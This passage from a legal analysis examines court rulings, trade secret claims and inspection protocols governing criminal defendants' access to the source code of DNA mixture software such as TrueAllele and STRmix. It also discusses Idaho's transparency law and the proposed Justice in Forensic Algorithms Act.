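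Bove took the complaint about fairness seriously but replied that "*Daubert* is not a criminal discovery device". He wrote that defendants have other protections, including the prosecution's duty to disclose evidence favourable to the defence. That duty covers what the prosecution and its investigators hold, but a private developer normally keeps its source code to itself.

### When nobody can be made to produce it

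In *The State of Georgia v. Royheem Delshawn Deeds*, Judge Wall (2026) ruled on a request for TrueAllele's code from a defendant facing the death penalty. She had earlier found the code material to his defence, citing the higher standard of reliability that applies when the State seeks execution. But because Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, is in Pennsylvania, a court there reviewed the subpoena for the code and quashed it. Wall then held that the Georgia prosecutors did not possess the code and had no duty to produce it.

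Deeds asked Wall to exclude the result instead. By the time she ruled, in February 2026, the State had dropped the death penalty. She cited that change and the experts' testimony in finding that others could validate the program without its code, and she admitted the evidence. The code could still reveal as much about TrueAllele as before, but part of what had changed was how much certainty the case required.

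Deeds had made the showing that a discovery request normally requires and still received nothing. A judge in Wall's position could exclude the result unless the company cooperates. That would be hard on prosecutors who never had the code, but they chose the program, and the risk of exclusion would give them a reason to choose one that defendants can inspect.

### The other rulings

The Cybergenetics list of access rulings covers 24 cases. Courts ordered access in three of them, and a higher court reversed one of those orders. The list omits *Ellis*. The table gives the main decisions on TrueAllele.

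| Case | Court and year | How the question arose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foley* | Pennsylvania appeals court, 2012 | Admissibility | Admitted without the code |
| *Chubbs* | California appeals court, 2015 | Discovery | Order for access reversed |
| *Robinson* | Pennsylvania trial court, 2015–16 | Discovery | Access refused |
| *Simmer* | Nebraska Supreme Court, 2019 | Admissibility | Admitted without the code |
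| *Watson* | Virginia trial court, 2019–20 | Discovery | Access ordered |
| *Pickett* | New Jersey appeals court, 2021 | Discovery, during an admissibility hearing | Access ordered |
| *Ellis* | Federal trial court in Pennsylvania, 2022 | Discovery | Access ordered |
| *Wakefield* | New York's highest court, 2022 | Admissibility | Admitted without the code |
| *Deeds* | Georgia trial court, February 2026 | Both | Code material but not produced; result admitted |
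| *Anderson* | Federal appeals court, March 2026 | Admissibility | Admitted without the code |

Every order for access followed a discovery request, but a request did not guarantee access. In *Robinson*, the judge refused access after hearing experts in December 2015 and refused again two months later. *Watson* is a weak precedent for defendants because nobody had moved to quash the request when the judge first granted it.

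The court heard expert testimony in 15 of the 24 cases, and Cybergenetics lists no order for access in any of those 15. Many of them were admissibility hearings, where a defendant was unlikely to get the code anyway. The experts may have persuaded judges that the code was unnecessary, but the pattern is weak evidence of who had the better argument.

### Having to name a fault before looking

Defendants complain that courts want them to point to a fault in code they have not seen. Bove dismissed Anderson's concerns as little more than speculation that people make mistakes and software sometimes malfunctions, and refused to allow "a fishing expedition". An Oregon court had used the same phrase against West's request for a breathalyser expert. In *Chubbs*, the California court reversed the order because the defendant had not shown specifically enough why he needed the code.

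One of Anderson's experts cited an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. Perlin had said in *Pickett* that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines, so the average would imply roughly 1,000 errors. Bove objected that nobody had connected this average to TrueAllele itself. His objection was fair because most errors in a program may have no effect on a likelihood ratio, and an industry average doesn't show which ones do.

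When defendants ask to read the code, the courts' main reply is that they can test the software for wrong answers instead. This is a good reply if the fault is random. A tester who tries 1,000 samples has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that strikes one sample in 10,000 at random, but the chance that it affected the defendant's own sample is only 1 in 10,000. The reply works badly for a fault triggered by something unusual that the defendant's sample has and the test samples lack.

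Abebe and colleagues propose choosing similar test samples, which could deal with this problem. Anderson's team had the chance to do that, so the refusal in his case is easier to defend than a refusal to someone who receives only published papers.

Bove also answered that one of Anderson's experts had already examined TrueAllele's code in *Ellis*, under a protective order, before that case ended in a guilty plea. The expert said he would have liked more access, but he identified no fault from that review that was relevant to Anderson's argument. Anderson did not ask for relief from the protective order so that the expert could say more. Perlin adds, in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, that Anderson accepted in the motion that the software had been tested, peer reviewed and published.

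This counts against Anderson, whose lawyers could have asked. But the episode also resembles Adams's experience with STRmix, where others cited his restricted reviews as evidence that the code was sound.

*Pickett*'s test largely avoids this circularity. The defendant needs an expert who can explain what the material would reveal. The defense can point to faults in similar programs and does not have to find one in the program at issue. The Appellate Division said expressly that errors in FST and STRmix did not mean TrueAllele had them. *Ghigliotty* shows that the test still screens out unsupported requests. However, a defendant who can't afford an expert like Adams may never pass it.

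### How one ruling supports the next

*Foley* was the first appeals decision on TrueAllele. The Pennsylvania court reasoned that scientists could validate a program without public access to its code. It cited two peer-reviewed studies but did not mention that Perlin was an author of both. The Appellate Division listed six later decisions, including *Chubbs* and a trial ruling in *Wakefield*, that had relied on *Foley* without further scrutiny, and called the result a "house of cards".

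Bove cited *Foley* again in 2026, but he had more evidence to consider. The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed. Perlin had helped write seven of those eight. Bove considered this a matter for cross-examination because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed the papers. The objection that later courts merely repeat *Foley* is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, although more studies of the program's output still don't examine its code.

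Prosecutors also cite a program's acceptance elsewhere to avoid a hearing. In *State of Georgia v. Monte Baugh, Thaddeus Howell*, they asked the Coweta County Superior Court to accept without evidence that TrueAllele was scientifically established, which is called taking judicial notice. The court heard experts anyway. A New York judge recently ruled on STRmix without hearing experts.

*People v Chartelain* concerned a loaded pistol that police found in the boot of a car Marvin Chartelain had been driving (Gopee, 2025). The city's medical examiner judged that swabs from the grip and trigger held DNA from five or more people, too many to compare under its rules. It judged that a swab from the slide held DNA from three people, and STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 1.15 million for Chartelain being one of them.

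Chartelain agreed that scientists generally accept STRmix, but he objected to the step before it, in which an analyst estimates how many people contributed DNA. If the slide also held DNA from five people, the laboratory should not have made the comparison. He submitted figures from the medical examiner's office indicating that its estimates were wrong about 17% of the time for three-person mixtures, 46% for four-person mixtures and 87% for five-person mixtures.

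The Gopee court accepted that a wrong estimate would make STRmix's result less accurate, but refused to hold a *Frye* hearing. It cited an earlier three-day hearing on STRmix in *People v. Bullard-Daniel* and the program's adoption by 57 American laboratories. In New York, a *Frye* hearing does not cover whether an analyst properly applied an accepted technique in a particular case, so the court left the error rates to cross-examination.

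This decision follows the state's rules, but the earlier rulings had found that STRmix was generally accepted, which Chartelain did not dispute. Those rulings could not show whether this analyst had correctly counted the contributors to the DNA sample. Gopee also found that Chartelain had raised nothing specific to his own test, though Chartelain had pointed out that the two other swabs from the same gun seemed to hold DNA from at least five people.

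Appeals can make a program's legal record look stronger than it is. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts nine appellate rulings on TrueAllele's reliability, all favourable, but leaves out *Pickett*, which concerned access. The highest courts of Nebraska (2019), New York (2022) and Georgia (2023) did affirm rulings that admitted the program.

The supreme courts of Maryland and Louisiana did not go that far. Cybergenetics' press release *Maryland Supreme Court precedent* announces a precedent from Maryland's court, but its text explains that the court declined to hear Tyrone Harvin's appeal in January 2025, after a lower appeals court had upheld the evidence in 2024. The company also writes that Louisiana's Supreme Court "upheld" the ruling against Corlious Dyson, but its own list records that the court denied his petition in November 2025. A high court that declines a case leaves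 the lower ruling in place without deciding whether it was right.

The only decision on the list later than *Anderson* is *State of Ohio v. Mordecia Black*, in which an Ohio judge admitted TrueAllele on 29 October 2026 after a *Daubert* hearing. *Anderson* did not bind that judge, because the Third Circuit's rulings bind only federal courts in its region. That region includes New Jersey, where state trial courts follow *Pickett*. A defendant there may have a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court, at least while the state's judges still regard the software as novel.

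## Trade secret claims and the replies to them

A defendant who convinces a judge that source code matters may still not get it, because the developer can claim it as a trade secret. Trade secret law lets a company sue people who steal or misuse its confidential information. A separate protection, called an evidentiary privilege, lets the company keep that information out of a court case even if it is relevant. Critics of secrecy in criminal trials object to the privilege, not to the right to sue.

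### What makes source code a trade secret

*Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) identifies three conditions common to American definitions of a trade secret, though the definitions vary. The information must be secret, it must be more valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. TrueAllele's code easily meets these conditions. *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, an unsigned court statement dated January 2022, says that Cybergenetics keeps the code on secure computers and withholds it even from most of its employees. Laboratories that buy TrueAllele receive only the executable. In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division accepted that the code was a trade secret.

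With a patent, the inventor publishes the invention and in return can stop others from using it for a limited period, even if they invented it independently. A trade secret can last forever, but its owner can act only against people who obtained or used it improperly, for example by theft or by breaking a confidentiality agreement. It is not improper for a rival to work out the same thing alone or by taking the product apart.

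A company can use both patents and trade secrecy. Cybergenetics has patented TrueAllele's technology, but the patents do not disclose the code. Copyright also protects the code automatically. It stops a rival from copying the text, but not from writing different code that does the same job.

### From the claim to the protective order

In New Jersey, the owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The Appellate Division explained that in a criminal case, the party resisting disclosure must first show that the material is a trade secret. The defendant must then show a sufficient need for it. The judge weighs that need against the owner's interest in secrecy, but a defendant should get whatever a fair trial requires, even if the privilege applies. A protective order can limit who sees the material and what they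 do with it.

Courts weighing disclosure should consider protective orders, because an expert who inspects code under a court order poses much less risk than publication. Some judges have given this little weight. In *Washington v. Fair* (2017), Judge Spearman decided that "a substantial risk of financial harm to Cybergenetics" outweighed the usefulness of disclosure. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the Idaho legislator Greg Chaney (2019) similarly criticises the court in the California case *Chubbs* for letting the developer withhold the code entirely when it could have ordered confidential disclosure. Chaney adds that this was probably the first American appeals court to recognise a trade secret privilege in a criminal case.

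In *Robinson*, the Pennsylvania judge found that the code was not material to the defence, but she also worried that Perlin might refuse to testify if she ordered him to produce it, which would badly damage the prosecution's case. That concern was realistic, but it is a poor reason to refuse access. Denying access for this reason rewards a developer for being willing to withhold testimony, and it prevents the defence from testing the prosecution's evidence.

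### Perlin's case for secrecy

Perlin argues that disclosure could destroy his company. Cybergenetics has spent millions of dollars over two decades on TrueAllele, its main product, and at least ten other groups have developed similar software. Anyone with the source code could easily copy the program. Patents would not fully protect it, because enforcing one can cost tens of millions of dollars.

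Perlin does not trust protective orders to keep trade secrets safe. A reviewer could share or sell what they learned, or use it in another program. If the secret got out, a court would typically make the offender pay the company's legal fees, but that would not restore the secret or its commercial value. He cites five cases in which he says such orders failed, including *Apple v. Samsung*.

Perlin also argues that defendants do not need the code. Cybergenetics has published the core mathematics in scientific papers and patents, and it gives defendants a summary. They can run TrueAllele over the internet for free, while laboratories pay a base licence fee of $40,000. More than forty validation studies have tested the program without using its code. Perlin quotes STRmix's developers as saying they found every coding fault in their own program by examining its output.

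He thinks reading the code would be hopeless anyway. At ten lines an hour, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours to read, or about eight and a half years of full-time work.

Finally, he points out that defendants benefit from TrueAllele too. He lists 14 people whose cases involved its use by innocence projects or in challenges to convictions. If disclosure put Cybergenetics out of business, people like them would lose a source of evidence.

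The strongest point in this argument is that the disclosure of a trade secret cannot be undone. A judge who refuses access can reverse that decision later, although the defendant may be in prison by then.

Perlin's other arguments are less convincing when taken together. He cites the ten rival groups as evidence both that competitors would exploit the code and that the published method is enough to build such a program. If those groups managed without his code, it cannot be essential for competing with him. He answers that nobody has successfully replicated TrueAllele. But if that is so, the code must contain something important that neither competitors nor defendants can learn from the publications.

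He could reply that the missing part is unrelated to accuracy, and he does say that a review might reveal secrets of that kind. Code that only makes the program faster might be an example. But speed and accuracy can be hard to separate, as STRmix's catch-all allele shows.

His claim that reading the code would reveal nothing meaningful is also hard to reconcile with his fear of what a reviewer might learn. A thief could copy code without understanding it, but a protective order can bar the reviewer from taking a copy away.

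### Defendants are not competitors

The law professor Rebecca Wexler is the best-known critic of the trade secret privilege. Her article "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets", published in the Stanford Law Review in 2018, argues that the privilege has no long history in criminal cases, harms defendants and is unnecessary. The privilege also gives companies more protection than trade secret law, because that law targets people who take information improperly, while the privilege applies even to a defendant who asks a judge for it. *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (Samuelson, 2017) explains that judges created the privilege in most states and could therefore correct it without waiting for legislators.

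The Appellate Division took a similar view in *Pickett*, reasoning that intellectual property law exists to stop business competitors from stealing confidential information, not to hide relevant information from the parties to a prosecution. The court could not ignore New Jersey's trade secret privilege, because it covers criminal cases, but this view of the law's purpose helps explain why the judges preferred a protective order to refusing access.

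In patent disputes, companies often have to show confidential material to the other side, which may be a direct rival. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty*, an essay in the Houston Law Review, finds that courts in those disputes have generally limited claims of trade secret privilege, and argues that criminal defendants should have a stronger claim to disclosure than patent litigants. The comparison is persuasive about the risk of copying, since a public defender has no competing product. It does not fully answer Perlin's worry about experts, who may work for several clients, but a judge can bar anyone with an interest in a rival program.

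### Would disclosure discourage innovation?

The Pennsylvania court in *Foley* wrote that nobody could market TrueAllele "if it were available for free". This reflects a standard economic argument for secrecy. A rival that can copy a product without paying to develop it can undercut the original company, so fewer companies will invest in new products.

Siems and colleagues doubt that this would happen with forensic software. Developers already have to publish their general methods to get results admitted in court, so the code would save a rival only the work of programming and choosing settings. Copyright would still forbid straightforward copying. If courts also ordered the rival to disclose its code, the original developer could check it for copying.

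A new program also needs its own validation studies, and laboratories are reluctant to switch. When Cuyahoga County in Ohio considered buying TrueAllele, officials listed its success in admissibility hearings as a "great advantage", because the laboratory would not have to go through such a hearing itself. Siems and colleagues imagine a company that obtains TrueAllele's code and tries to sell a cheaper version. The company pays for studies, offers deep discounts to nervous laboratories, and then faces a copyright lawsuit from Perlin.

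The argument is weakest on how much an early start protects a developer. American courts had been hearing TrueAllele evidence for several years before one accepted STRmix in 2015, yet most of the states that adopted such software later chose STRmix. Siems and colleagues attribute this partly to John Buckleton's standing among forensic scientists and partly to the earlier TrueAllele rulings, which had made courts more comfortable with the technique. Neither being first nor keeping its code secret protected Cybergenetics, TrueAllele's developer, from a well-connected rival.

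Siems and colleagues would go beyond protective orders and make the code public in most cases. Their evidence supports publication less well than it supports protective orders. They infer the likely harm from how the market works, not from sales before and after a disclosure, and publication would let every rival study the code and write its own version. They accept that a protective order may be appropriate for a program that is also sold to ordinary businesses, where copying would be harder to detect.

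### What happened when others opened their code

The makers of STRmix have resisted court orders to produce its code, but they let defence experts inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. Nathaniel Adams reviewed it in 2015. STRmix still became the most popular choice among laboratories adopting this kind of software, which suggests that showing code to defence experts is not ruinous. It might have sold even better without the inspections, however, and its restrictions on experts are tight, so its success is evidence about controlled access, not publication.

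New York City's medical examiner argued that the court should respect its "property rights" in FST, but in 2016 a federal judge ordered it to show the code to the defence. The news organisation ProPublica later persuaded the court to lift the protective order, and the code became public. FST was an in-house program, so it had no sales to lose to a copycat. It was damaged by what reviewers found, and New York laboratories moved to STRmix. A private company might reasonably fear losing customers in the same way, but trade secret law is meant to protect valuable know-how from rivals and doesn't exist to protect a faulty product from criticism.

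EuroForMix and several other programs for analysing DNA mixtures are open source, so anyone can already get working code. Siems and colleagues found in 2022 that Colorado was the only state to have made much use of an open-source program, Lab Retriever, and that the state had since adopted STRmix. This fits both their argument that code alone does not win customers and Perlin's view that open-source programs lack the quality control forensic laboratories need. Neither explanation is a reason to expect a laboratory to abandon TrueAllele because a defence expert had read its code.

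The five failed protective orders that Perlin cites all come from civil cases. By the date of his declaration, defence experts had reviewed the code of both STRmix and FST, but he gives no example of a leak from a criminal case, or of a DNA software company losing business because of a leak. He had every reason to include such an example if he knew of one. A serious leak therefore seems unlikely, though one could have gone unnoticed, because a rival could hide an idea borrowed from a reviewer in its own secret program.

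Cybergenetics has itself accepted some inspection, which makes it difficult to argue that any inspection would threaten the company's existence. In its 2020 motion in *Watson*, the Virginia case, it told the court that its standard materials invite the defence to review the code under confidentiality. After the judge ordered disclosure, the company made the code available at a law office near the courthouse, while asking the judge to reconsider. In *Pickett*, too, the State was willing to allow an inspection on its own terms.

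### Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools

Idaho has removed the trade secret claim for pretrial risk assessment tools, which score defendants on risks such as missing a court date. Judges use the scores when deciding on bail. Chaney drafted the law, House Bill 118, after reading Wexler's article. His first version would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected groups before courts could use it. Users of the tools more or less admitted that they could not meet this requirement, so legislators dropped it and kept the transparency rules.

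Chaney expected developers to fight the bill, but John Arnold, whose foundation had developed a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, supported it. Only the state's association of criminal defence lawyers opposed it, pointing to an existing agreement on a broader package of legislation for 2020. The bill passed the House 66 to 2 and the Senate 33 to 0. According to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (EPIC, 2019), Idaho was the first state with such a law, which took effect on 1 July 2019.

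Idaho's statute *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) lets the public inspect and test the data and records used to build or validate a tool. Defendants can review every calculation behind their own scores. In criminal and civil cases, a tool's builders and users cannot invoke trade secrets or other intellectual property to block discovery of the public material. The list of that material does not mention source code, but it includes "information" used to build the tool. The law was still in force in 2026.

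Arnold warned that private companies might leave the field if they could not protect their intellectual property, and suggested that philanthropists build the tools instead. Idaho's courts still have tools to use. In November 2024, the Idaho Supreme Court (2024) approved two, the Public Safety Assessment and one from Virginia, and ordered that from January 2025 courts could consider only approved tools. Their availability is weak evidence about commercial harm, because a charitable foundation does not need to make money from its tool. The law also does not help an Idaho defendant facing TrueAllele or STRmix, since it does not cover DNA software.

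### The proposed federal law

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would cover DNA software. Representative Mark Takano of California first introduced it in September 2019. Wexler's CV (2025) lists it as an attempt to write the 2018 article's proposal into law. Takano introduced new versions in 2021 and, with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania, in February 2024.

The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* would abolish the trade secret privilege for relevant evidence in criminal proceedings "in the United States courts". That phrase normally means the federal courts, while most of the rulings on TrueAllele come from state courts. The bill goes well beyond the privilege, however:

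- Defendants would receive the source code and an executable copy of the version used in their case, along with earlier versions.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set testing standards, test each program on realistic samples and publish the results.
- Results would be admissible only if the program had been submitted for this testing and had not changed materially since its last test.
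- Developers and users would have to give up any legal claims against the defence team for analysing or testing the software.

The bill's definition of forensic software includes programs based on machine learning. Judges could still issue protective orders under the bill, because it leaves the ordinary rules of criminal procedure in place.

None of the three versions became law. The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so as of late 2026, federal judges decide trade secret claims case by case.

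Abolishing the privilege would have less effect than the 2024 bill's direct right to the code. Without the privilege, a defendant would no longer have to overcome a claim of secrecy, but a judge could still find the code immaterial, as in *Robinson*, or admit the software's result without disclosure of the code, as in *Anderson*. Under the bill, Anderson, whose case was federal, would have received the code without having to explain why he needed it.

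## The terms on which experts may inspect the software

A defendant who wins access to source code still has to settle where the expert will sit, what will be on the computer and what the expert may write down. These terms determine which tests the expert can run, and therefore which faults the expert can find. Disagreement over them can also stop a review from starting. In *Pickett*, the court postponed argument at least seven times while the two sides failed to agree on terms.

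### Three sets of terms

According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, Cybergenetics first offered to let the defence's expert inspect the code at a time and place the company chose. A company representative would supervise, and a camera would record everything. The expert could take handwritten notes but would have to hand them over afterwards, and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for a breach.

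The State later dropped some of these conditions, including the inspection fees and the demand for the notes. It offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office, but still insisted on the $1,000,000 and wanted the defence to buy $3,000,000 of liability insurance. The trial judge's ruling, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2020), records the State's complaint that the defence wanted "unfettered access".

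The defence's proposed order was much stricter than that. It kept the code on a stand-alone computer from Cybergenetics and barred anyone with an interest in a competing product. It differed from the State's terms mainly in letting the expert use whatever software the review needed and save excerpts for a report.

The makers of STRmix offer access without a court order. They report that defence experts have been able to request the program's code, a trial copy and its testing records since 2016. The table uses the April 2020 version of this offer (STRmix, 2020).

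| Term | Cybergenetics' first offer in *Pickett* | Defence's proposed order in *Pickett* | STRmix's 2020 offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The company chooses | Not fixed; the company supplies the computer | A law office in Akron, Ohio, unless both sides agree on another |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant filming | None specified | A company representative |
| Tools for examining the code | None; the expert cannot compile or run it | Any software the review needs | NetBeans, a program for reading and editing code |
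| Notes | Handwritten, then surrendered | Notes, excerpts and screenshots | Handwritten, or typed on the company's computer |
| Penalty for a breach | $1,000,000 automatically | Civil and criminal sanctions, if the breach is wilful | A court injunction and the company's legal costs |

New Jersey's Attorney General told the state's Supreme Court that STRmix's restrictions resembled those Cybergenetics wanted (Schwartz, in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*). The two sets of terms are similar in requiring a supervised room and banning phones and storage devices. They are less similar in what they let an expert do in the room, and STRmix's terms include no fixed fine.

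A standing offer of access spares the defendant a fight over whether to allow it. However, STRmix's makers keep "sole discretion" over every disclosure, can change the policy without notice and charge the defence the full cost. A defendant may have no alternative to accepting these terms. In *People v. Superior Court*, a California case about STRmix, the prosecutor declared that the laboratory could not supply the program, its code or even the user manual, and that the defence could get them from the developer by signing a confidentiality agreement.

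An offer of inspection can also make a judge less inclined to order disclosure. A judge in Washington, DC, refused to order prosecutors to produce STRmix's code, noting that its owners would show it to defence experts on request. He also thought such a review unnecessary, according to a company press release, *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (PR Newswire, 2019).

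Cybergenetics has since moved towards the terms of its competitor, STRmix. Its *Access to TrueAllele Casework Software by Legal Teams* (2023) repeats much of STRmix's wording, allows typed notes and mentions no fixed fine. Neither company promises in its policy to give experts a copy of the code that they can turn into a working program.

### Building and running the program

Programmers call this step building, or compiling. A reviewer who has only the text can do a static review, which means reading the code or scanning it with automated tools. In a dynamic review, the reviewer runs the code in a debugger, a tool that pauses the program after each instruction and displays the values calculated so far. An expert could use it to follow the defendant's own DNA data through the program and see where a doubtful peak gained or lost weight.

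In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania had used TrueAllele to link Ellis to a handgun left in a car, with a likelihood ratio of 21.4 trillion. Judge Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania called the DNA evidence central to the case, followed *Pickett* and ordered disclosure of the software's code under a protective order.

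The defence teams in *Ellis* and *Pickett* were first offered a read-only iPad, a pen and some paper, which was less than they had expected. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reported in March 2021 that both teams had since won a copy they could run and test. But in *Pickett*, the state's Supreme Court had granted a stay on 4 March while prosecutors sought to appeal, and in *Ellis*, what the experts received was much less useful than a copy they could run and test.

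On paper, the *Ellis* protective order was generous. It covered the version of the code from the case, the outside libraries the code relied on, the engineering documents, and records of bugs and false inclusions from the developer's validation study. One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews, describes what arrived (Matthews (2022), in *Litigating DNA Software Panel*). One computer ran TrueAllele but showed nothing of its inner workings. A second held source code that the reviewers could not build, for four reasons:

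- many of the libraries and some of the code files were missing;
- the remaining files were in one undivided heap, without the folders that normally group related files;
- the computer had an operating system on which developers did not normally build TrueAllele;
- there were no instructions for building it.

Matthews compares the first computer to a running car with a locked bonnet and the second to a pile of parts from a dismantled one. Even one of the prosecution's experts agreed that nobody could tell from this material which parts of the code had processed Ellis's data.

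The prosecution replied that the reviewers could test the parts one at a time and run a public set of DNA profiles from Rutgers University through the working copy. Testing parts separately can catch a wrong equation, but not a fault in how the parts work together. The public profiles could reveal false inclusions, but they could not rule out a fault that only Ellis's data triggered. Matthews adds that nobody could confirm that the working copy came from the code on the other computer, because a programmer can change code without changing the version number.

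The prosecution also said that a complete build would put Cybergenetics' trade secrets at too much risk. Matthews says it never explained why building the program was riskier than reading it. Building it does add some risk, because a thief would find a complete, orderly program more useful than a disorganised set of files. But a locked computer with no internet connection protects both equally well. The restriction therefore gave Cybergenetics little extra protection and kept the defence from running its most informative test. The reviewers in *Caneiro* also failed to build STRmix.

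STRmix's offer includes a separate executable for 60 days, for $150. The expert may run it only on data from the case and only with the laboratory's own settings. A later licence from STRmix (2024) still limits the expert to that one case. The expert can therefore repeat the laboratory's calculation, but cannot create test samples like the client's to measure how often the program gets them wrong unless the defence buys the software and the compulsory training.

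### Searching 170,000 lines

Perlin argued that reading the code would be pointless because it would take an estimated eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The Appellate Division concluded instead that an offer to let someone read the code by eye is not meaningful access if reading it takes that long.

*Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, written for *Ellis* in February 2021, puts the effective reading rate for code at about 200 lines an hour. At that speed, reading TrueAllele would take 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The rate comes from research on software in general, and TrueAllele's dense mathematics is probably slower to read. Even five months of an expert's time would be far too expensive for most defendants.

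Neither figure matters much, because reviewers start with a question, such as how the program decides whether a small peak is stutter, rather than reading the code from start to finish. They search for the function that decides this, find every place that uses it, compare its equation with the published one and run it on test values. If the answer lay in 500 lines, reading them would take 50 hours even at Perlin's rate. An integrated development environment, the standard program for writing code, makes this practical by linking each use of a function to its definition. The same work takes far longer on an iPad without search, or when the files aren't organized into folders.

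STRmix's record supports this targeted approach. Its makers report that, of the 14 faults they had found in released versions by February 2021, 11 came to light when someone calculated intermediate results separately and compared them with the program's. This supports the makers' view that testing finds more than reading the code does, and it counts against any inspection that allows only reading. The makers offer the defence an "Extended Output" that lists these intermediate steps, so an expert can make such comparisons without seeing the code.

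STRmix gives reviewers NetBeans, a development environment in which they can search the code. Its documents are less helpful. Under the policy, reviewers get the same requirements document, written for version 2.5.11, with the code of every release from 2.3 to 2.7. An expert who finds a mismatch in version 2.3 therefore cannot easily tell whether it is a fault or a requirement that changed later. The policy also says that no issue-tracking report exists for versions 2.3 and 2.4. Adams and Matthews regard missing records as evidence in themselves, because a gap can show that developers did not follow common engineering practice.

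### Notes, colleagues and fines

A ban on copying stops a reviewer from taking the program away. Cybergenetics went further and required handwritten notes, which make it hard to record a fault accurately. One misplaced bracket can change what a line of code does, so an expert who miscopies a line may fail to prove a real fault. The Appellate Division cited an article on software lawsuits that called such a rule "burdensome in the extreme", because even the programmers who create modern code don't write it by hand. Letting the expert save a few short excerpts, which the court keeps under seal, would protect the rest of the program just as well.

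Supervision prevents secret photographs. It also shows the company which functions interest the defence, and so how the defence plans to attack the evidence. Filming makes this worse, because the company can study the recording later.

Limits on communication are meant to keep the secret within a small group, but a single reviewer rarely has all the necessary knowledge. Suppose a line of code ignores by-products, called stutter, that are one repeat longer than the true allele. A software engineer might see nothing wrong, but a geneticist would see that the program could mistake stutter for another person's DNA. Adams objected that Cybergenetics' ban on email would keep him from consulting biologists and statisticians. STRmix's terms let an expert share information with colleagues who need it and accept the same duties in writing, but the code stays in the inspection room. Matthews recommends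 terms that let several experts work together without all travelling to one place.

Perlin's concern that nobody can restore a leaked secret is a good reason for serious penalties. But the $1,000,000 would have been due even if the expert had been careless, and whether or not the company lost anything. Adams did not believe any expert would accept this. The Appellate Division found no other source code order with such a term, and noted that courts can already punish violations as contempt. Since a public defender may struggle to find even one qualified expert, a fine that scares that person away can prevent the review.

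### Using the findings in another case

Letting an expert use what they learn in only one case reduces the number of people and court files through which a secret could leak. It also means the next defendant has to pay for the same discovery again. The defence's own proposal in *Pickett* allowed the material to be used only to prepare Pickett's defence.

STRmix's terms are better on this point, because the confidentiality agreement published with its offer (STRmix, 2020) lets experts use what they learned if another defence team hires them for a later STRmix case. They must first tell the company which case it is and what form the disclosure will take, which gives the developer early notice of the defence's plans. The agreement also requires experts to return their notes and summaries after the first case, or destroy them with the company's consent, so they might have to rely on memory in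 the later one. The permission doesn't help a defendant who hires a different expert.

### What patent courts allow

Companies that have to show source code to a rival's expert in a patent dispute can adapt a model order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Under this order, the code stays on a secured computer in a secure room with no network, as it would under STRmix's offer. But the company must provide the code in searchable form, and may watch the expert only to prevent copying. The expert can ask for paper copies of limited portions for reports and court filings.

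The model also lets the company object to an expert within 14 days after the other side names the person, and the two sides must then confer within a week. If they go to court, the company has to prove that the risk of disclosure outweighs the need for it. The standard procedure reveals the expert's name and recent clients, which could disadvantage a defendant who has not decided whether to call that expert. An alternative clause lets an expert who does not work for a competitor remain anonymous.

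As the Innocence Project pointed out in *Pickett*, the model sets no financial penalty. A direct rival's expert can therefore inspect code without facing the fine that Cybergenetics demanded from Pickett's expert.

These terms are still not enough for a DNA case. The model does not cover building or running the code, and a patent dispute may not require either. Matthews explains that reviewing code for signs of copying differs from reviewing it for errors. An expert can often show that two programs use the same method by comparing their code, but an expert who suspects that a program mishandles certain samples needs to run it.

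Product safety cases may be a closer comparison. In the litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued a protective order specifically for source code (*In re*, 2011). Courts therefore have experience of protecting code in disputes about a product's safety rather than copying.

### A workable protocol

*Ellis* shows why the expert needs the exact version used in the case, in a form they can build, with its libraries, its folders and a debugger. The expert should first run the case data through the newly built program and check that it gives roughly the ratio in the laboratory's report. That would answer Matthews's doubt about whether the code and the working program matched. If the ratio is very different, either the expert has the wrong code or the difference is an important finding.

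The company should also name a developer who will answer questions about installing and building the program. The *Ellis* reviewers had no instructions and were missing files. A TrueAllele developer might have solved both problems in an afternoon. The court could cap the hours spent on this help, and it could forbid the developer to share the questions with the prosecution so that asking them would not reveal the defence's strategy.

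A deadline would prevent negotiations like those in *Pickett*. The defence there filed its brief asking for the code in August 2019, and the case was still on appeal in March 2021, almost four years after the shooting. A company that does not deliver a working copy in time should face a consequence, such as having the software's result excluded. The expert should have a deadline too, so that a review cannot delay a trial indefinitely.

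A judge has to be available to settle disputes as they come up, because neither side can foresee every missing file. Under STRmix's offer the company decides, but in *Pickett* the Appellate Division told the trial judge to keep control of the order after issuing it. Patent judges already rule on small details. K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 case in which the judge decided who had to justify requests for paper copies and whether the plaintiff could make electronic copies.

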